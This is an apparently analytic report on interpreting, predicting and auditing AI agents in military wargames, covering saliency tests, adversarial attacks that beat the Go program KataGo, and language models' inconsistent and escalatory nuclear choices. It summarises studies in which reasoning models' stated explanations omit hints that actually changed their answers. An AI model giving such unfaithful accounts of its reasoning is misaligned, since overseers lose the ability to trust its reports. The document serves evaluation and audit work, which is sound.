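The British consultancy Frazer-Nash relied on heatmaps and replays in a project for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues describe the resulting system, Red Force Response, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. The system trains a Red agent to find responses to a Blue course of action, and they tried it on two invented scenarios.

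The coastal scenario used the commercial simulator Command: Modern Operations. Blue followed a fixed plan to seize a stretch of coast with two tank groups and a frigate, and would succeed within an hour if Red did nothing. Chance and colleagues compared three sets of rewards: one for moving, attacking and winning, one for "curiosity" (reaching situations that a separate network had failed to predict), and one that combined the two. The agent trained on the combined rewards did best, winning 85 per cent of its campaigns.

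In the air scenario, which ran in Frazer-Nash's own, simpler simulator, Blue armour advanced on two bridges under the protection of missiles and fighters. Red had to destroy the armour before it reached them. Red had strike aircraft, aircraft for attacking air defences, four fighters, and a satellite that sent periodic observations of the whole area through a ground station. A Red unit earned 1 point for each Blue unit it destroyed. Each surviving Red unit earned another point when all the Blue armour was destroyed, and Red units received a small penalty at every step.

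After 17,587 training campaigns, the agent won 91 per cent of 200 evaluation campaigns, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a single user. The agent had learned to win this scenario, but beating one person's plan is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good planning staff.

The replays showed how the agent, playing Red, won. Red held its aircraft for attacking air defences at the edge of missile range until they could all attack at once, then sent its strike aircraft against the armour. Anyone can check this description by watching the games. Chance and colleagues warn that a real Red commander might not accept the risks the agent took.

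Chance and colleagues' reading of the heatmap is harder to check. Red's fighters gathered in the south-west, where a Blue strike aircraft came to attack the ground station. They inferred that the agent had learned it won more often when the satellite's observations kept coming, and so had to protect the station. But the strike aircraft was also worth a point, so fighters that had learned only to collect points for kills would have gathered in the same place. Chance and colleagues report no test that would distinguish the two explanations.

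If the fighters protect the station, a Blue planner can draw them away from the bridges by threatening the station. If they chase the aircraft, a decoy almost anywhere might work.

Removing the station would be a good test, provided that Blue's aircraft still flew its old route. The simulator would also have to keep sending Red the satellite's observations. Otherwise the fighters might scatter only because they could no longer see the aircraft. A second test would keep the station and send the aircraft somewhere else. The two explanations predict different heatmaps:

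| Change to the scenario | If the fighters protect the station | If the fighters chase the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the station, keep the aircraft's route and the observations | They no longer gather in the south-west | They still gather in the south-west |
| Keep the station, send the aircraft elsewhere | They stay near the station | They follow the aircraft |

To test separately whether satellite observations help Red to win, the analyst could leave the station in place, switch off the observations and see whether the win rate falls below 91 per cent. None of these tests would show why training produced the behaviour. To find out, the developers could train another agent with no points for the strike aircraft and see whether its fighters still went south-west. This would be practical, since training and evaluating the original agent took about 16 hours.

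The agent never trained without a ground station, so it might behave oddly in the first test simply because the situation is new to it. Moving the station a short distance would be a gentler change, and several small changes that all supported the same explanation would be more convincing than one large one.

### Checking whether an explanation is true

Researchers have often skipped this kind of test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about learned agents that other researchers had supported with saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

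Atrey and colleagues then tested some interpretations of saliency maps. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known claim is that learned agents aim to open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map is bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. But when the researchers moved the tunnel by reflecting the wall, the bright area did not move with it, so the brightness seemed to depend more on location than on the tunnel.

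In Amidar, the game that Charles River also used, the saliency map was bright on the displayed score, as though the agent used the score to navigate. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same, so a viewer could not have told from them how badly the agent was playing. The researchers also noticed that enemies near the player tended to look brighter, but they measured this and found no meaningful relationship between distance and brightness.

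These were small agents in simple games, and saliency methods have changed since. The objection applies more widely, though, because people interpret a heatmap of fighter positions with the same kind of guess as a bright patch on a screen. Atrey and colleagues still recommended using the maps to form falsifiable hypotheses. Each hypothesis states which feature stands out, what situation the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the game itself and checks the prediction. They also warned against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. Deleting the ground station and the satellite observations together would be an example.

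Combat simulations suit this approach because an analyst can rerun them with one bridge missing, if the software allows it. Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function to their bicycle simulator to restart it from any state. An organisation buying a wargaming agent could ask for the same function in the contract.

Language models need the same testing, even though they give reasons in plain English. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a test in which a researcher inserts a piece of information into the prompt, then records whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the information. The explanation counts as faithful if both happen or neither does.

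Suppose a model playing Red plans to attack from the north. The analyst adds a sentence saying that a senior officer favours the south, and the model switches to the south. If the model's explanation mentions only better roads, it is unfaithful because it omits the officer's opinion, which changed the plan. The explanation would also be unfaithful if the model had stayed with the north but given the officer's opinion as a reason.

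Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The test inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's working acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Earlier tests had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, both released in early 2025 and since replaced by their makers.

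Using a simple keyword search, Young also found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An analyst who saves only the final answer could therefore lose the most useful evidence. The hints were artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, though not perfectly so.

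There are good objections to treating these percentages as the rate at which models give false reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short explanation leaves things out, and an officer who explains a plan in three sentences isn't lying by omitting some of the reasons for it. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging the hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

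*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. Asking for an explanation can alter the decision, and so can an irrelevant change to the prompt. In the example above, the model might have switched to the south after any added sentence, or just by chance. The analyst can partly control for this by running each version of the prompt many times, including one that replaces the officer's opinion with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the plan moves south in 40 runs out of 50 with the opinion and in 5 out of 50 with a remark about last month's weather, the opinion almost certainly had an effect.

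*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* also uses its test as a training reward. The reward is higher when the model's explanation mentions an inserted factor only if that factor changed the decision. This could make the model's stated reasons more dependable. An analyst would still want to test the trained model on military scenarios, because a model that has learned to report inserted factors may still not report an assumption about Red that it picked up from its training text.

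### What people learn from explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers usually measure whether it helps by asking people to predict the agent's next move.

Anderson and colleagues tested explanations of an agent's moves with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the reward decomposition, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

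Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. Its forecasts included large penalties for damaging friendly forces even when it was attacking an enemy, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. For an analyst, finding a fault like that could be more useful than a general improvement in understanding.

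More information helped participants describe the agent but sometimes made its moves harder to predict. Predictions showed no sign of improving over the session in any group, and their accuracy depended heavily on the situation. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, most participants failed to predict it, regardless of which explanations, if any, they had seen. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

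Madumal and colleagues had better results with causal explanations. They divided 120 people recruited online among four conditions: no explanation, a simple explanation naming the relevant variables, and two versions of the causal explanation. After watching clips of the StarCraft II agent, participants predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8.

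Participants' average score for predicting the agent's behaviour was 8.53 with no explanation, 8.97 with the relevant variables, and 10.90 with the better causal version, a statistically significant improvement over both of the others. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Participants predicted slightly less accurately when the agent's behaviour was new to them than when it followed a pattern they had seen.

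The technology in both experiments is now outdated. The agents were small, and the researchers had reduced the games to a few choices. The experiments' most lasting lesson is that a study should test description, prediction and trust separately, because an explanation can improve one without changing the others.

The expert study in *CausalXRL* is recent but very small. Zhang and colleagues asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. Each player worked under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one, they saw the causal graph for the current position. In the other, they could look back through earlier positions and see numbers showing how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice.

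The players got all 8 predictions right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory, which seems right. If each player answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and four did equally well. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so chance could easily produce a result like this. The graphs were also sometimes hard to read. One expert was confused by a pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other, and needed the experimenter's help to see that the arrows represented a choice about what to build.

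## Predicting what an agent will do in a new scenario

Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what an agent will do. The explanation studies used prediction to test whether people had understood an agent, but analysts also need predictions to prepare for a game. Before using a learned agent as Red in a wargame, an analyst wants to know whether it will play sensibly, or at least that it won't ruin the game.

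An agent can be predictable without being interpretable. Suppose a trained network always takes the action with the highest score, and the simulation has no random element either. The network will then play the same map the same way every time, so after watching one game, an analyst can predict every move on that map without knowing the reason for any of them. If a bridge on the map is moved two kilometres north, the network might cross the river correctly or leave its whole force waiting where the old bridge was, and the analyst has to run it to find out which.

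The other agent is a script that picks an enemy unit in range at random and fires at it, but never fires at anything within 500 metres of a town. Its author can fully explain every shot but cannot predict which of three tanks it will fire at next. The author does know the odds, and that the script will not fire on a town if the map marks towns correctly. For many purposes, a firm limit like this is more useful than the ability to predict each shot. Players would also get little practice from an opponent whose every move they could predict.

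### Win rates and single decisions

The Red agent in Frazer-Nash's air scenario won 91 per cent of 200 evaluation campaigns. If future campaigns vary only as those 200 did, its long-run win rate is probably between 86 and 94 per cent. This range is useful for predicting how often the agent will win, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will do in the next campaign. The win rate would be the same whether the agent always won in one way or in six, and whether its defeats were narrow or total.

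An agent's win rate is easier to predict than its behavior in a single game because the oddities of single games average out. An instructor choosing between two practice opponents may need only the win rate. A commander who will carry out a plan only once gets no benefit from this averaging, so the analyst has to ask how the agent behaves in that situation.

Learned agents surprise people for four main reasons: randomness in training, scenarios or opponents unlike those they trained with, narrow weaknesses that an opponent can find, and, in language models, random sampling and sensitivity to wording.

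### Chance in training and unfamiliar scenarios

Reinforcement learning usually starts from random weights, and the agent tries actions partly at random. The same code, reward function and scenario can therefore produce a different agent when the random seed changes. One agent might learn to hold a bridge and another to let Blue cross and then attack from the flank, with both winning nine games in ten. Test results for one agent may not apply to its replacement, even if only the seed changed. The analyst should record which set of weights produced a result and, if the budget allows, ask for several agents trained from different seeds.

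A trained network has no built-in way to reject an unfamiliar position, so it still scores every action, and the scores may look as decisive as usual. In a small example, Charles River's Amidar agent did much worse once the researchers removed a single enemy. Separate software has to warn users when a position is unlike the training data.

It is hard to say which scenarios are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text covers so much. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Anyone who knew the history could have predicted the invasion, but it would be useless to an analyst studying how 1812 might have gone differently. League and Dawson suspect that the models were repeating history instead of reasoning from the state of the game. They propose starting with an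 exact historical scenario and changing it in steps to find the point at which the model stops following the historical record. Most defence wargames are about future wars, so a model that repeats the past could mislead an analyst without making any obvious mistake.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Narrow weaknesses are the hardest to find by ordinary testing, because an agent can have them and still play superbly in almost every game. The best-documented cases come from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself.

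In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to a position, but it could not read the weights. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo into forming a closed ring of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged, and then captured the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

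Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added practice games that began from hand-made ring positions. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to train against each other. They also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was to blame. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

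| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games at most | 42% |
| Different type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary | 78% |

The last column is for programs that used 65,536 steps of look-ahead per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only about 64.

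The defences did help, but one new adversary still beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 steps of search, though in only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on training the defender. Most of the successful attacks varied the ring's shape or the stones inside it. Human players find all of these variations about equally easy to handle, so the programs had learned to avoid particular rings but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

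A failed attack was weak evidence of safety. Some defenders in the nine-round series looked strong because the adversaries trained to beat them did poorly, but the final adversary beat those defenders too. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether current versions have the same fault.

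Go has exact rules and a limited choice of moves, and KataGo has probably had far more practice than any wargaming agent will get, so wargaming agents are unlikely to have fewer gaps. Whether the gaps matter depends on the use. Players who face the same practice opponent for months, as in the Marine Corps tournament, will probably find its weaknesses and share them. An enemy is less likely to have a copy of a headquarters' planning agent to train against, but may not need one, since Wang and colleagues' adversary also beat some other Go programs that it had never trained against. A buyer can at least use the same method to look for gaps, by training an adversary against a frozen copy of the agent and reporting how much computing it took to win.

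### Asking a language model the same question again

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely word. An early draw can change the rest of the answer, so the same model may recommend a blockade in one run and negotiations in the next.

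*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change their answers when asked the same question again. It asked eight models each of its nuclear policy questions five times, at a temperature of 1, and shuffled the answer options every time. The 76 escalation scenarios offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

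Requiring all five answers to match is a demanding test. A model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 85 per cent of the time would pass on only 44 per cent of prompts. However, it would give at least four matching answers on about 84 per cent of prompts, and the models tested did so on only 67 per cent. On some questions, they must therefore have given their most common answer much less than 85 per cent of the time.

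Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, so tests of a model's advice to one country may not predict its advice to another. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

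Staff officers usually want a written recommendation, which is harder to compare than a multiple-choice answer. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written advice to the US president in a crisis over Taiwan. They scored the difference between each pair of answers, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. All five models exceeded this threshold. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now, while the second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting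 crews use flares and sound cannons.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that answers still varied at a temperature of 0 when they reworded the prompt. Across 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, the answers differed about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2. An analyst who uses a temperature of 0 may therefore get the same answer every time, while a colleague who phrases the question differently gets another. The models in this study are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

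Wording can also make a model more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries in a 14-day crisis. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the standard instructions and a temperature of 1, the average score per country was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduced it to 3.33. At a temperature of 1, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting reduced it to 2.76. That request took up fewer than 50 of the roughly 1,800 words of instructions.

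Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model with ten runs per condition is weak evidence for that. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a Red that always backed down would score very well despite being useless as an adversary. The result still shows that an analyst needs the exact instructions and settings to predict how a model will behave, since a few dozen words can halve its escalation.

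### Why models escalate in nuclear crises

The most widely reported surprise from language models in wargames is how readily they use nuclear weapons. In 2024, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* reported that all five models it tested escalated in hard-to-predict ways but rarely used nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much more nuclear use. Its 21 games used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, described in words and ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

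Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The first figure may be slightly too high because it appears to count every action that scored 450 or more on Payne's scale, and that range includes two options that are only threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The games also show how far an agent's past behaviour can mislead. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. An analyst who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained, and its opponents made the same mistake. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's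 random accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results from their own game but did not get them at first. Red and Blue set their own aims, wrote their moves freely and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. When they finally told Red to resolve the border dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so the results are a reason to investigate and not much more.

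One explanation for the escalation is the text the models were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of the writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and relatively little is about backing away from nuclear use or ending a nuclear war early. A model trained on it would have many examples of escalation to draw on. League and Dawson suggest instead that the game's objectives may be the cause.

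Payne's rules give some support to the second explanation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models were not shown the scores attached to their options, but they were shown the changes in territory. A concession would normally have lost ground, which may be why no model made one. According to one scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action". In Jensen and colleagues' questions, which had no territory to win, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. But those questions also differed in many other ways, and the models still threatened nuclear force quite often.

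The rules cannot fully explain the escalation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two explanations are also compatible, since an objective could give a model a reason to escalate while its training text suggests how.

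Matlin (2026), in *Position*, names another possible cause, escalation through adjudication. If a language model also umpires the game, its description of an ambiguous move could worsen the crisis before either side has chosen to escalate. This would not explain Payne's results, because fixed formulas resolved the moves in those games.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effects of the game. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary two things: whether the game sets a goal, and whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu. The existing evidence covers three of the four combinations, though it comes from different models and scenarios:

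| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | Ways out found (League and Dawson, a few runs) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson, a few runs) |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested in either study | Nuclear use in 95% of games (Payne) |

If models do not escalate in the untested combination, where they have a menu but no set goal, the goal is probably responsible for the escalation. If they do, the menu has an effect of its own. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough, which seems reasonable. With 100 runs for each combination, a difference between nuclear use in 20 per cent of games and in 40 per cent would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

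The experiment uses only one model, so it cannot test the training-text explanation directly. To do that, researchers could give a copy of the model extra training on de-escalation and play both versions through the same four combinations. They should also try several goals, because a model might escalate when told to "settle the dispute on your terms" but not when told to "settle the dispute without losing the alliance", or the reverse. Analysts also choose a goal when they write Red's instructions, often without testing how it affects the model's behavior.

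### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an analyst wants to be sure that a learned Red will not do something unacceptable, such as using chemical weapons in a game about a border skirmish. The analyst runs 300 independent games and it never happens. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of 300 clean games in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

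(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1 per cent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation instructions eliminated nuclear actions in ten runs. With so few runs, as many as a quarter of future runs could still include one. Even a rate of 1 per cent may be too high for some purposes, because a command that ran 100 games a year would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one unacceptable move that year.

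The calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If a network always takes its highest-scoring action and the simulation has no randomness, 300 runs of one scenario will be identical and count as one. If a language model plays 10 scenarios 30 times each, the 30 runs of each scenario will tend to be similar, and in the worst case all 300 runs provide little more evidence than 10 would. Jensen and colleagues treated the scenario as the unit of analysis for this reason. With a fixed budget, running 300 scenarios once each is usually better than running one scenario 300 times.

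The bound also holds only for new scenarios produced in the same way as the tests, with the same mix of situations. If every test had the bridge standing, 300 clean runs give no bound for games with the bridge down. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines shows how much one change can matter. The bound does not hold against an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as KataGo's adversary did, because that opponent chooses the situations in which the agent fails.

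League and Dawson warn that repeating one model's runs cannot reveal its bias, because the same bias affects every run. This matters for judging whether the model's choices are right or resemble a human adversary's, but repetition is still a good way to predict what the same model will do in the same kind of scenario.

### Writing predictions down before the run

Failure rates do not show whether the analysts themselves can foresee an agent's behaviour. A simple way to find out is to make them commit to predictions before each run. It could work like this:

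1. Someone outside the team prepares perhaps 40 scenarios, half similar to the agent's training or earlier test games and half different in a stated way, such as a missing bridge, a new deadline or an unusual opponent.
2. The analysts receive each scenario with whatever they would have in practice, such as records of past games and any explanations that the software provides.
3. Each analyst writes down probabilities for a few specific decisions, such as "Red commits its reserve before turn 6: 70 per cent", and lists anything that the agent will certainly not do.
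4. The outsider keeps the predictions, runs the scenario and records what the agent did. If the agent or simulation is random, the outsider runs it several times.
5. The team scores familiar and unfamiliar scenarios separately.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast that Red will commit its reserve scores 0.09 if Red does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a team averages 0.10 on familiar scenarios and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones, it predicts the agent well in the familiar scenarios but would have scored better on the unfamiliar ones by answering 50 per cent every time.

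The team should also compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as forecasting that the agent will repeat its most common past move. If the analysts do no better than the rule, their theories about the agent are not improving their forecasts. The team should separately report anything on the "certainly not" list that does happen, even if its average score is good.

Payne's games come close to this test, except that the models themselves made the forecasts, predicting their opponent's next action before each move. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. But the options were unevenly spaced on the scale, so 50 points could cover the distance from limited economic sanctions to a ground advance. Scoring named decisions would suit a wargame better than scoring distances.

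The most important errors were also not visible in the averages. Between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

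## Auditing an agent's result

An audit is a third party's attempt to reconstruct a result from the records and find fault with it. The auditor might be a reviewer from another department, or a staff officer who has to act on the result and doubts it. Auditability is the degree to which the records make an audit possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way for autonomous agents in general, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a run and after it.

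An auditor can check much of an agent's result without knowing why the agent chose its moves. Suppose the log of a game shows a Red tank battalion crossing 40 kilometres of farmland in 20 minutes. That is 120 kilometres an hour, which is too fast for tanks on farmland, so the auditor can reject the result without examining the network. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that an auditor needs a record of the actions that matter to the rules, not of every internal state of the model. The UK MoD's directive on military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), likewise accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision in human terms, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk.

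An agent can also be interpretable without being auditable. A three-rule script is easy to read, but if its author ran it once and kept no log, nobody can check what happened. Nian and colleagues treat interpretability as largely a matter of how complete the record is. This approach fails for a neural network, because even a perfect record of its weights and moves does not explain why it made those moves.

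### What the record has to contain

An auditor of a learned agent's result needs at least eight records:

| Record | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|
| Agent version (the exact weights, or the exact release of a language model) | Whether the agent in the briefing is the one that played |
| Training scenarios | Whether the test was new to the agent or one it had practised thousands of times |
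| Reward function, or a language model's instructions | Whether the agent won by doing what the analyst cared about |
| Simulator version and settings | Whether a fault in the simulator produced the win |
| Random seeds | Whether a particular game happened as reported, move for move |
| Inputs | Whether the agent had information that a real Red could not have had |
| Moves and rulings | Whether Red did what the briefing describes, within the rules |
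| Human edits | How much of the plan came from the agent, and which runs people threw away |

Each log entry needs enough detail for an auditor to use. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back. The wargaming equivalent would be "Red artillery fired" with no target. They also show that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable. If a game forbids firing within 500 metres of a town without the umpire's approval, and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether Red broke the rule, however many shots it records. The auditor should report this as "undecidable", separately from "complied".

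Failed attempts belong in the record too. An umpire might reject Red's plan twice and then accept a third version that differs by one word. If the log included only accepted moves, this would look like an ordinary turn.

An auditor needs a second record to establish that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which matches common claims to the evidence each one needs, recommends checking the log in both directions against an independent record that every relevant action must reach. In a wargame, the simulator can usually provide this record by logging the orders it receives, which the auditor can compare with the agent software's log of the orders it sends. If an order appears only in the simulator's record, a person may have typed it in.

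The auditor also has to know that nobody changed the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection. The weakest is an ordinary file that anyone can edit, and the next is a file that accepts only additions. The third is a hash-chained log, where each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The strongest adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They tested language models that use software tools, but a delay of that size would hardly matter in a turn-based wargame either.

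Researchers sometimes lose experimental records. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, includes an older experiment on whether an agent trained to fly one type of fighter could fly others. Each agent flew 960 test engagements in each of five aircraft, but only the aggregate results survived. The researchers therefore made a claim only about the simulator's flight controls, not about whether one training method was better than another, which would have required results from several training seeds.

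### Can anyone repeat the run?

Suppose an analyst reports, from 500 games between a learned Red and a scripted Blue, that Red wins 90 per cent of the time by the northern road. The auditor should first check which games that figure covers. The move log might show that Red went north in 200 games and won 180 of them, and went south in the other 300 and won 150. Red's overall win rate would then be 66 per cent, and the 90 per cent would apply only to games in which the agent chose the northern road.

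The agent may have chosen the northern road only when conditions favoured it, for example when Blue's reserve started in the south. To check this, the auditor can order Red north from all 500 starting positions. If Red still won 180 of the 200 favourable games but only 90 of the other 300, it would have won 54 per cent of all the games by the northern road. A Blue planner who saw only the original figure might fortify the road, even though moving the reserve would have helped as much.

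The auditor can then replay the same games or play new ones. An exact replay needs the same weights, simulator version and seeds, and should produce the same moves. If the moves differ, the record is probably incomplete, although small differences in arithmetic between computer chips can also change the moves. Exact replay may be impossible with a language model that runs on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw the model. The auditor can still check the model's saved replies against the orders and rulings that followed.

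Playing new games tests whether the result was luck. If Red won 180 of the first 200 games (90 per cent), the win rate in another 200 could easily be up to 6 percentage points higher or lower by chance. A win rate of 85 per cent in the new games would be consistent with the original result, but 75 per cent would not.

Neither method would reveal that the analyst had picked the best of many agents, so the record should include discarded runs. If a team trains 20 agents, each of which would win 70 per cent of games in the long run, and tests each in ten games, the chance that at least one wins nine or more is about 96 per cent. A report on that agent alone would be accurate about its ten games but would greatly overstate how good it is. Testing that agent in new games would expose the error.

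A language model acting as umpire is another source of variation. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this variation using 378 player actions from nine games with scripted players. Each action succeeded if a die roll reached a target number. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the umpire set a different target. Rerunning a model changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it adjusted a target from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the target alone.

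Many of the changes did not show in the totals. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Similarly, a repeat of the northern-road games could produce the same 90 per cent even if what happened at the river crossing changed. One published finding from the exercise depended on only 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared. Epstein recommends stating how many rulings each conclusion depends on, logging the reason for each ruling, and having someone who did not write the scoring rules audit a sample. The experiment measured only the stability of the rulings, so an umpire that made the same mistake every time would have scored very well.

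### Is the win an artefact of the simulator or the reward?

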